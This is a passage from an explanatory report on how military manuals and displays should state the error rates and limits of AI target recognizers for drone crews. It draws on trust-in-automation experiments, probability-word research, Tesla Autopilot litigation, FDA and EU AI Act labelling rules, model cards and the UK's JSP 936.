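3. Check visibility at the target. If it is 2 kilometers or more, go to step 5.
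4. Confirm the contact with a second sensor.
5. Continue with the attack checklist.

The crew can complete the first two steps before takeoff, so only visibility is left to check during the attack. This gives the crew less to remember, but it works only if they use the checklist for every contact. The checklist also can't include many other conditions, because each one takes time to check while the target may be moving.

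Leaving the other conditions as warnings in the manual also has a drawback. Suppose the manual has 40 warnings about the recognizer and each one matters on one flight in 50. On average, fewer than one applies per flight, and the crew has to recall it from among the 40. Adding another warning could prevent an accident, but it also makes the others slightly harder to find and remember. A writer should have to show that a new warning's benefit outweighs the attention it takes from the others. Including a number in the warning may help a little, because people remember warnings better when they contain injury statistics.

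The service could test this directly by randomly assigning crews either to read the dust warning in the manual or to read it and also have the steps on their checklist. A few weeks later, instructors would add dust to a simulator session unannounced and count how many crews confirmed the contact. If the checklist raised the share from 50 to 70 percent, the service would need about 93 crews in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 20 crews in each group, it could reliably detect only a much larger improvement, from 50 to about 90 percent. A small drone force might not have 186 crews, but it could pool results from several exercises if the wording and the checklist stayed the same.

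## What do operators do when told how reliable a recognizer is?

A crew that remembers every figure in the manual can still use the recognizer badly, because knowing how often it errs is not enough to know when to overrule it. The closest experiments used a simpler device, a rifle-mounted aid that helps a soldier tell friends from enemies.

### The rifle aid and its "unknown" reply

Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarizes three experiments that a University of Toronto team ran with Canada's defense research agency. The experiments studied infantry versions of the Stinger team's interrogator, which use a laser on the rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. An "unknown" reply from these aids is just as ambiguous as one from the Stinger interrogator.

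Wang, Jamieson and Hollands ran the first study. Their 24 participants did a simulated shooting task without an aid, and then with aids that differed in how reliably an "unknown" reply indicated an enemy. The researchers told half of the participants the true reliability. The others had to work it out from experience, which they found difficult. Those who were told the reliability matched their shooting to it more closely.

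### How much should the figure change a decision?

The researchers needed a standard of correct reliance to judge whether someone relied on the aid too much or too little. They took it from signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, how well a person tells enemies from friends, from response bias, how readily he shoots when unsure. A simple count of mistakes mixes the two together. Both measures come from the share of enemies and the share of friends he shoots.

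The calculation resembles the one for the 2-kilometer limit, and *c* is again how many times as bad a wrong shot is as a correct one is good. Suppose that a share *r* of the "unknown" replies come from enemies. The soldier also has his own view of the person. Let *L* be how many times likelier that appearance is for an enemy than for a friend. The odds that the person is an enemy are then *L* × *r*/(1 − *r*), and shooting is worthwhile only if those odds exceed *c*:

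*L* > *c*(1 − *r*)/*r*

| "Unknown" replies that come from enemies | Smallest *L* for shooting, *c* = 1 | Smallest *L* for shooting, *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.26 |

With an 80 percent aid and *c* = 1, the soldier should shoot even if the person looks up to four times as typical of a friend as of an enemy. If he considers a wrong shot five times as bad, he should shoot only if the person looks slightly more like an enemy than a friend. A soldier who applies the same standard with a 60 percent aid and a 95 percent aid is ignoring the difference in their reliability, regardless of what he reports on a questionnaire.

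The percentage in this formula is the share of replies that are right among the people the soldier actually meets, so it already includes the base rate. A drone crew that reads "false-alarm rate in dust: 10 percent" would have to calculate that share. The Toronto result is therefore better evidence for telling crews what share of "target" labels is right than for printing a false-alarm rate in a manual.

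### Stated trust and decisions to shoot

In the first experiment, participants who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it. However, belief and reliance were not highly correlated. Bryant concludes that belief affects reliance through trust. That is plausible, but correlations cannot show which causes which. A participant who followed the aid and did well might have come to trust it afterward.

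The second experiment changed how the user activated the aid and what form its reply took. These changes affected how much participants trusted the aid but generally not how much they relied on it. If the researchers had used only questionnaires, they might have reported an effect that hardly changed participants' decisions to shoot. Lee and See (2004) wrote in their review, *Trust in Automation*, that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. Researchers publishing through the Australian Army Research Centre criticized earlier work on AI and moral decisions for relying on surveys alone, so they recorded what participants did in realistic simulations when they had to shoot or hold fire.

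Explaining why an automated aid might err can lead people to trust it too much. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had Cameron University students use an automated aid to decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

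This is awkward for manual writers, whose drafting rules favor giving the reason for a warning. A manual might explain that the recognizer mislabels tractors because their engines look like those of armored vehicles in a heat image. That makes the mistake understandable, but may also make it seem rarer or more forgivable than it is. Because the explanation doesn't include how often the mistake happens, a crew could end up trusting a bad recognizer more. Putting the error rate next to the explanation might prevent this, but Dzindolet and colleagues' finding is about explanations and doesn't show whether this would work.

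Students looking at slides are also not under fire. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports an experiment closer to combat. Twelve military police soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light and fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with an identification system that was either 100 or 60 percent reliable. The goggles and the system's reliability both had statistically significant effects. But the experiment varied the reliability itself, so it cannot isolate the effect of telling soldiers how reliable the system is, and a manual can change only what soldiers are told.

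### Before the mission or at the moment of decision

A short text read beforehand can change how people shoot. In another experiment from Bryant's project, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and met a series of armed figures. Before each block of 12 encounters, they read a short text on the screen, and the researchers varied whether it mentioned a general threat. When it did, the reservists reported enemies more often but were not significantly better at recognizing real ones. They also mistook friends and neutral figures for enemies slightly more often, though that difference was only marginal.

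A briefing about the base rate could have the same effect on a drone crew. If an intelligence officer says the road is full of enemy armor, the crew will presumably accept "target" labels more readily. This is appropriate when the report is accurate, but dangerous if the armor has already left.

Warning people in advance that advice is unreliable may do very little. According to UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a university news release, about two-thirds of people in simulated life-or-death decisions let a robot change their minds when it disagreed with them. The researchers had told them that the robot had limited capabilities and could be wrong, and its advice was in fact random. Suppose someone who is right 70 percent of the time alone receives random advice, which contradicts half of his decisions, and he gives way in two-thirds of those cases. His accuracy falls to about 57 percent.

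Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found that participants did adjust when they knew how reliable the aid was. The two results may still be compatible, because the disclosures were so different. The Toronto participants received a figure, while those in California received a general caveat, much like "the recognizer may misidentify vehicles in dust". A robot that disagrees with a person face to face may also be harder to ignore than a light on a rifle.

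The third Toronto experiment, by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, moved the reliability information onto the aid's display. The team considered two kinds of gauge and a symbol that dims and breaks up as reliability falls, then tested the symbol and one of the gauges. They also compared showing the identification and its reliability together with showing them separately. The degrading symbol raised sensitivity, and the combined format led to more appropriate reliance. One likely reason is that a soldier who has to look in two places will sometimes look in only one. The experiment compared only displays, so it does not show how well the participants would have done with the same information on paper.

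The most direct evidence on timing comes from aviation. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested a neural-network aid that helps pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw a continually updated indication of its confidence. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a first response that was not working. Even a pilot who remembers the overall figure well cannot use it to decide which particular piece of advice to reject.

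Newer work has mostly followed this direction. *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability* (Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh, 2026) argues that explanations given outside the task are poorly suited to time-critical work. Wilchek works at a U.S. Army research center, and the paper concerns headsets that overlay information on the user's view. It argues for a design but doesn't test one. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues had 35 participants assess simulated threats at sea, to provide a baseline for an AI aid that will estimate its own reliability. Only the comparison with the aid switched on would be relevant to manuals. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) studies pilots who direct uncrewed combat aircraft. Like the live-fire study, it examines the effect of an aid's accuracy rather than the effect of what users are told about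 it.

A wrong figure can also do more harm on a display than in a manual, and the invented recognizer's confidence score was wrong where targets were scarce. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots benefited from confidence information that was meaningful in their simulator. The more effectively a display gets crews to act on its figure, the more important it is that someone has checked that figure under the day's conditions.

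### What readers understand by "may" and "likely"

Most warnings give no figure, only a word such as "may" or "likely", and people read such words very differently. In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had helped write it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. He recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that an official who read the estimate took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

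Military readers also disagree about what expressions of probability mean. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, describes a test in which 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports assigned percentages to sentences that differed only in the expression of probability. They largely agreed on "better than even" but disagreed widely about the other expressions.

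One remedy is to define the words. American intelligence agencies have an official scale, and so does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The two scales do not match:

| Phrase | American intelligence agencies | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
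| May | Not defined | Not defined |

When the air is clear and one vehicle in ten is a target, 84 percent of the invented recognizer's "target" labels are right. Such a label is "very likely" to be right on the scale of probability words that intelligence officers use, and "likely" on the one that climate scientists use. Neither scale includes "may", the word that warnings use most. In a Navy manual, "may" also expresses permission, so the same word gives permission in "the crew may rely on the label" and states a risk in "the label may be wrong".

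Defining a probability term also does not ensure that readers understand it as intended. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages interpreted sentences from IPCC reports. In every sample, people placed the probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, underestimating "very likely" and overestimating "very unlikely." When the sentences gave the numerical range beside the term, people's answers moved closer to the official meaning and they distinguished better between the terms.

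This is good evidence that a word with a number is better than a word alone, but it does not show that the combination is better than a number alone. One reason to keep the word is that a crew that reads "10 percent" has to judge whether that is a lot, and the writer has presumably thought about this for longer. But a correct word can describe the wrong quantity. On either scale, a recognizer with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent is "very unlikely" to label a given non-target as a target, yet in dust, when one vehicle in ten is a target, more than half of its "target" labels are wrong.

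### Rates and counts

People who receive exact figures often make the same mistake themselves. Base-rate neglect is judging how likely something is from the evidence in a particular case while ignoring how common it is in general. In the best-known demonstration, *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results* (Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys, 1978) asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely someone with a positive test result was to have a disease. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people.

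Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people and one sick person will test positive, so someone who tests positive has about a 2 percent chance of being sick. Only 11 of the 60 people asked gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95 percent. They were educated and had time to think. A crew would need the same arithmetic to work out from a false-alarm rate how likely a label is to be correct.

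The problem is easier in natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group of cases with the base rate left in, such as the count of 50 healthy people and one sick one. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave students such problems in both forms. The students reasoned correctly in 16 percent of cases with percentages and in 46 percent with natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined many such experiments in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* and found lower figures, about 4 and 24 percent. The format clearly helps, but about three-quarters of the answers were still wrong.

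A manual writer can spare the crew the calculation by printing the result as a count:

> In dust, with 100 targets among 1,000 vehicles, model version 4 labels 170 vehicles as targets. Of these, 90 are not targets.

Counts help only if they come from a realistic mix of targets and non-targets. Test reports often use equal numbers of each, as in the earlier table with 100 of each. In dust, that table shows 80 targets and 10 other vehicles labeled "target", so a reader will conclude that 80 of 90 "target" labels, or 89 percent, are correct. That is true on a road where half the vehicles are targets, but where one in ten is a target, only 47 percent of those labels are correct. Natural frequencies are supposed to keep readers from neglecting the base rate, but this table, which looks like a set of natural frequencies, encourages them to neglect it.

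The printed count also holds for only one base rate, so the manual would need several counts, just as the table needed several columns.

### An experiment with a page and a display

None of these experiments compares a limit printed in a manual with the same limit on a display. McGuirl and Sarter come closest, but they gave one group an overall figure and the other a changing one, so the benefit could come from the content as much as from the timing. A test useful to manual writers would keep the content the same and change only where and when operators read it.

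Such a test could use four groups of trained operators. The first reads the counts for clear air and dust on a manual page two weeks before the session. The second sees the matching count beside each label during the session. The third gets both, and the fourth gets neither. All four groups view sensor pictures with the recognizer's labels and decide whether to attack each vehicle. Dust appears without warning. A wrong strike loses as many points as a correct one gains.

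The formula for the rifle aid gives a standard for judging operators' decisions. In clear air there are 18 wrong "target" labels for every 95 right ones, so an operator should attack when *L* exceeds 0.19. In dust there are 90 wrong labels for every 80 right ones, and the threshold rises to 1.13. An operator who uses these figures fully should therefore demand about six times as much evidence from the picture in dust as in clear air. One who has forgotten the page, or never read it, may demand no more in dust than in clear air. The researchers can estimate the ratio between each group's two thresholds from the targets and non-targets it attacks. They can ask about trust only at the end, so that the question does not remind anyone of the manual.

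Each operator would see many pictures, which reduces the number of operators needed. Clear air requires the most pictures because only about 16 of every 100 "target" labels there are wrong, so observing about 48 decisions on mislabeled vehicles would take about 300 "target" labels.

In a second session, the researchers could reduce the share of targets to one vehicle in a hundred and leave the page and the display unchanged, which would make both wrong. If the display group followed its figures more closely than the page group did in the first session, it might well make more wrong strikes in the second. A military service choosing between a manual and a display would want to know both results.

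A simulator is probably the only practical place to start. The Canadian project used a modified computer game on ordinary PCs, and Bryant describes this setup as cheap and easy to control but not very realistic. His team had to abandon a planned field test because the organizers of military exercises were reluctant to change their plans to suit an experiment. At one large exercise in Florida in 2008, the forward air controllers, who make key identification decisions, took part as staff running the event and produced no data.

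## How do other fields write down the limits of learned systems?

Partially automated cars also contain learned recognizers, and car makers print the limits of these systems in owner's manuals under headings such as "Warning" and "Caution". Medical-device makers, developers who publish models online and the British armed forces have their own formats. A format suited to a drone crew would state the conditions, the error rates and their uncertainty, and the model version, in a form that crews would actually read.

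### Car owner's manuals

Researchers collected the stated limitations from the owner's manuals of 12 partially automated cars and sorted them into 6 broad categories and 26 narrower ones. They also checked whether drivers get this information from the car itself, and suggested improvements. A driver on a wet road at dusk is unlikely to recall 26 kinds of limitation, so one that appears only in the manual does little to help him at that moment.

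In a typical Model S manual entry from the late 2010s, under the heading "Warning", Tesla told owners that the cruise control cannot detect all objects and may not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 miles per hour when the car ahead moves out of the way. This warning is more useful than "may misidentify vehicles in dust" because drivers can check their speed and see the car ahead change lanes. But like most military warnings, it doesn't include a failure rate.

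Long lists of conditions can also make matters worse. *Driver confusion over different implementations of driver assistance systems needs addressing*, from the European road-safety group ETSC, describes a 2019 report that criticized car manuals for long-winded explanations of the many circumstances in which a system may act when it shouldn't or fail to act when it should.

Wright, Svancara and Horrey, in *Consumer Information Potpourri*, reviewed car makers' websites and manuals and found that makers used very different names for systems with comparable functions, so what an owner learns from one car may not apply to the next. Armed forces could have the same trouble, since the Navy's mine recognizers in Project AMMO came from several developers. A service can at least require all its developers to use one format and one set of terms.

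In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety noted a growing concern that marketing and media coverage lead people to expect too much of partial automation. A vendor's demonstration may likewise lead a crew to expect too much of a target recognizer before they read the manual.

### The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla*

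In 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 20, and severely injured her boyfriend. The driver, George McGee, had been looking for a dropped phone. According to Tesla, he also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's braking.

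According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Tesla argued that it had adequately warned drivers through the owner's manual and through on-screen prompts to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot only for divided highways with limited access, but let drivers switch it on wherever the road had lane markings. Exlitem's *Jury Awards $329M in Fatal Florida Crash* reports that they also argued that the car's sensors could not tell a parked vehicle from the background. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer told the jury that the name Autopilot was misleading, according to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*.

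The point about highways matters most for manual writers, because the plaintiffs used Tesla's own stated limit as evidence against the company. Writing down where a system works shows that the company knows its limits. If the software could have enforced the limit, a jury may ask why the company left that to the driver.

On 1 August 2025 the jury found that Tesla had sold a defective product and that the defect was a legal cause of the harm. It assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver and one-third to Tesla (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla partly liable in Florida Autopilot trial, jury awards $329M in damages*). Tesla owed about $243 million, which was a third of the $129 million in compensation plus all of the $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, calls the verdict the first in America to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot (*Benavides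 v. Tesla*).

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in the summer of 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla has no legal basis when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce object to any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

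The verdict is weak evidence about the warnings. The jury made only a general finding of a defect, so it may have faulted the text, the car or both. The driver's foot was also on the accelerator, which makes it harder to say what a better recognizer would have changed. The verdict does show that printing a limit may not be enough to protect a company from liability.

### Medical labels

Medical-device makers separate three kinds of statement that a military warning tends to combine. The indications for use list the patients and purposes a device is meant for, the warnings cover serious hazards, and a separate part reports measured performance. For software that flags bleeding on brain scans, the maker might limit the indications to adults scanned on certain machines, warn doctors that a scan without a flag can still show bleeding, and report the share of bleeds the software found in a trial.

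This division would suit a target recognizer. The indication would list the terrain, angles and vehicle types on which testers tried it, the warning would be the instruction to confirm with a second sensor, and the performance data would be the table of counts. After retraining, engineers could replace the table and keep the warning unchanged, provided the new version had passed tests covering the whole indication.

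The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out what the labels of such devices should contain in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers. The law firm King & Spalding lists the contents in *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. They include:

- a statement that the device uses AI, with its inputs, outputs and degree of automation
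- the data used to develop the model
- performance data and the metrics behind them
- how the manufacturer will monitor performance
- "all known limitations"

The FDA wants this information in a format and at a reading level that suit the intended user. It also recommends a model card, a short standard summary of a model, and gives an example. Manufacturers submit the risk assessment to the FDA separately, in a risk management file, according to Mondaq's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*. American weapon programs divide the information in much the same way, putting the probability of a mishap in the hazard record and giving the crew the warning.

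The FDA published the draft on 7 January 2025, took comments until April and stated that it was neither final nor for implementation. *FDA Unveils Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Werner, 2025) still described it as a draft in a September 2025 update. It is unclear whether the FDA has finalized it since. Some commenters wanted clearer rules on when a changed algorithm needs a new submission, which is the same gap that Directive 3000.09 leaves with the word "substantially". The FDA partly addresses this through a separate procedure that lets a manufacturer get a plan for future changes authorized in advance and then make them without a new submission.

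The record before the draft was patchy. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023:

| What the researchers looked for | Devices that reported it |
|---|---|
| Any components of a study | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Study sites | 18.4% |
| Assessment of bias | 8.7% |
| Demographics of the participants | 4.5% |

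Among the studies with an available sample size, the median was 300. A tester needs roughly that many error-free trials to claim an error rate below 1 percent in a single condition, so the same sample could not also support that claim for a second scanner or another group of patients. Only six of the studies were randomized trials.

Evidence on how patients respond to labels is limited. *From assistance to autonomy*, a review of AI in heart medicine, describes research presented at an FDA webcast in January 2026. Telling patients about a device's approval, performance, oversight by their doctor and added value raised their trust by 14 to 19 percent and their willingness to use it by 13 to 18 percent. The researchers also identified 12 elements that patients need and drafted prototype labels. More trust is good only if the device deserves it. In Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments, an explanation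 also raised trust in unreliable aids, so a label test should include a bad device and check that trust in it falls.

### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is unusual in making error rates part of the instructions for use. Once its rules on high-risk systems apply, Article 13 will require providers to give deploying organizations concise, complete, correct and clear instructions. These must cover the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy the provider tested it against, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. They must also cover foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, the measures for human oversight, and any changes the provider had already planned when the system was first assessed.

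Under Article 13, the provider of the invented recognizer would have to state both the 2 percent false-alarm rate in clear air and that dust raises it. But the article doesn't mention confidence limits, and it wouldn't require the provider to print the 10 percent rate in dust next to the clear-air figure. Under the Act, the instructions go to the deploying organization, which then has to get them to the person at the screen.

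None of this applies to weapons, because Article 2 excludes systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If a police force later used the same recognizer to look for vehicles, the exclusion would not apply. A developer that supplied both the army and the police might therefore have to write better instructions for the police.

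### Model cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model. Its headings, which come close to what a crew needs, include the model's version and date, its intended and out-of-scope uses, the factors that may change its performance (such as lighting or camera type), the decision threshold, and how the developer estimated variation in the results. The developer should also report results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors. The base rate has no heading of its own, though a developer could put it under the test data.

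Many developers leave the most useful headings empty. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) searched 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, for words that indicate each section. The data are from October 2022.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
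| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Developers described how they made a model far more often than where it fails. This is understandable, since they already know the training settings but have to run tests to find the failures. The evaluation results they did report tended to be totals for a whole test set, which can hide a condition in which the model does badly. Of the limitations sections written for popular models, 89.2 percent contained disclaimers, such as "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but users can't learn from it when the model goes wrong.

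Newer figures look no better. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automated tool over 97,940 models on the same site to build a machine-readable inventory of each. The tool found technical limitations for 16.7 percent of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8 percent. It probably missed some entries, because it reported no intended use or performance metric for any model, whereas Liang and colleagues had found many cards with such sections. Every model had a version field, which software can fill in by itself, but somebody has to discover a limitation and write it down.

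Such percentages also depend on which cards researchers choose and how they count. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90 of 100 cards included evaluation metrics, and that developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found that the information was often vague. In its sample from Hugging Face, popular models were no better documented than others, which conflicts with Liang and colleagues' figures.

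It is even less clear whether people read the cards. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models over the three weeks before and after adding the cards. Downloads rose moderately. Users evidently noticed the cards, or at least preferred models that had them, but download counts don't measure whether anyone read the limitations and used the model differently. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, much less time than testing a model takes, so writing time is a poor excuse for leaving one out.

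### JSP 936 and other defense rules

The most detailed public military rule on documenting such limits is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. It applies to all British defense projects that include AI and gives object-recognition software for reconnaissance as an example. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

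| Subject | What JSP 936 requires or recommends |
|---|---|
| Information with each model | Must permit "risk informed use"; should include known errors and weaknesses |
| Operating context | Teams must define it and communicate it to operators and risk owners |
| Uncertainty | Models should provide measures of it that the various users can understand |
| Updates | Teams must test both existing and new behavior |
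| Conditions during use | Users must monitor whether they remain within the approved ones |

The ministry calls the approved conditions the operational design domain. It acknowledges that AI cannot be expected to be reliable outside this domain, and that nobody can guarantee that it will make no errors even within the domain. A crew that knows the domain's boundary but not the error rate could easily overlook the risk of errors inside it.

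Under JSP 936, operators must learn the operating context, but only the risk owner must have access to a model's known errors and weaknesses before anyone reuses or retrains it. The document recommends training operators on the system's limitations, including rare and difficult cases. A British crew could therefore learn that its recognizer is approved for open ground and practice with it in dust without ever seeing a false-alarm rate. The ministry's staff would still have met every compulsory requirement described here.

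In a cover note, the ministry describes the document as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. It has given teams a template for a model card, but the second part of JSP 936, which holds the guidance, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, an undated page on a military-ethics website.

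In 2026 the ministry's AI center published a handbook for practitioners. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes the handbook's model cards as short, living documents on a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. The handbook adds a system card for the risks and surroundings of the whole system, because a model card alone gives too little context. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* offers a similar template for national security agencies that buy AI from industry. A weapon manual would need the system card's information more than the model card's, because the camera, the altitude and the display all affect how a crew uses a label.

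The Pentagon's closest counterpart is the Responsible AI Toolkit, which its Chief Digital and AI Office released in 2023. The toolkit gives project teams assessments, questions and tools to use from planning through to operation, and has them record how they dealt with each risk. It is still officially part of the department's guidance, since DoD's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* tells readers to use the two documents together. The toolkit is written for developers and program staff. It could supply much of a manual's material, but it has no page format for a crew.

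Other recent documents give only general principles. A writer on The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, notes that Australia's defense AI policy of March 2026 does not yet define an operational standard for commanders who receive target recommendations from AI. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026) explains to commanders in general terms how AI works and what risks it brings. Such a handbook can prepare a commander to ask for an error rate, but it can't give the rate for the recognizer on his drones.

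### Interactive electronic manuals

Armed forces already have a way to match text to equipment. An interactive electronic technical manual stores its content in small units instead of pages, and shows a mechanic only the units that apply to the vehicle in front of him. S1000D, an international specification for such manuals, does this roughly as follows:

1. The writer marks each unit, or a single warning within it, with the configurations to which it applies.
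2. The organization records the configuration of each vehicle. Some properties, such as the serial number, are fixed. Others are conditions that can change, such as whether a certain modification has been installed.
3. The viewing software compares the two and hides whatever does not apply.

In this scheme, the model version would be a changeable condition. The writer would mark the warning about tractors "version 4" and the warning about buses "version 5", and each crew would see only the warning for its version. This solves the problem of a paper manual that prints warnings for several versions side by side.

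It also creates new ways to fail. If the unit's record still lists version 4 for a drone that received version 5 that morning, the manual shows the wrong warning, and the crew has little reason to doubt it because the page looks tailored to their drone. A paper manual with both warnings would at least have made them ask which one applied. It is safer to read the version from the drone itself. The software can compute a short code from the model file that changes whenever the file does, and the manual can look up the page for that code.

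The other failure occurs when nobody has written a page for the new version. Software that hides everything marked for other versions would show no warning, and a crew could reasonably take the blank page to mean that the recognizer has no known limits. The manual needs a default for unknown versions, such as "No tested limits for this version. Confirm every label with a second sensor." As an engineered safeguard, the drone could also reject any model that arrives without an approved page.

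S1000D also lets what a manual shows depend on conditions such as the weather. A crew could enter the visibility and the expected share of targets, and the manual would show only the matching line of the table. It would then be nearly a display, with the same weakness that a crew entering the wrong share of targets would get a precise but wrong answer. There is no public evidence that any service has linked a warning to a recognizer's version in this way.

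The table compares the formats on paper, which is often more complete than what people fill in.

| Format | Conditions | Error rates | Uncertainty | Model version | Evidence that users act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car owner's manual | Yes, in long lists | Not in Tesla's warning | Not in Tesla's warning | Not in Tesla's warning | Weak |
| FDA draft label | Yes | Yes | Possible, with the metrics | Not listed separately | Effects on trust only |
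| Article 13 instructions | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Planned changes only | None yet |
| Model card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Effects on downloads only |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Recommended, as known errors | Recommended | Retesting after updates | None public |
| Interactive manual | Yes, as a filter | If the writer includes them | If the writer includes it | Yes, as a filter | None public for recognizers |

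### Do written warnings shift the blame?

Critics suspect that written warnings serve mainly to protect the people who made the system. A developer who has printed "the operator must verify all labels" can point to that sentence after any accident, whatever the recognizer did. Elish (2019) calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because he takes the blame for a failure he had little control over and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

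The complaint is fair when the reader could not have followed the warning. In the earlier invented example, the recognizer labels 170 of 1,000 vehicles as targets in dust. If confirming each one with a second sensor takes two minutes, the crew needs 5 hours and 40 minutes. If their drone can stay in the air for only four hours, they cannot obey an instruction to confirm every label, and whoever wrote the instruction could have worked that out.

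Defenders of warnings reply that silence is worse, because a crew that has never heard of the tractor problem has no reason to double-check. Disclosure also reaches people who can do more than the crew. A commander may send a different drone, a buyer may insist on a better model, and an investigator can establish who knew about the fault and when.

American contractors have a legal reason to disclose known dangers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This shifts blame away from the contractor, but a contractor who hides a known fault loses the protection. The rule's weakness is that the contractor only has to warn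 the government, so the crew may still not be told.

The reply is a convincing argument for disclosure, but it does not justify relying on disclosure alone. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case objected less to the highway limit than to a car that let drivers ignore it. Under MIL-STD-882E's ranking too, expecting people to remember a limit from a manual is a poor substitute for software that enforces it.

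Responsibility can also be shared. The Florida jury divided it, and the British Ministry of Defence states in JSP 936 that the operator is not solely responsible for the behavior of an AI-enabled system. The document requires the chain of command to identify who is responsible for each contribution to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. Beside each warning about a recognizer, manual writers could print which office accepted the remaining risk and when. After a wrong strike, an investigator could then examine both the crew's decision to fire and the office's decision to field the recognizer with that fault.
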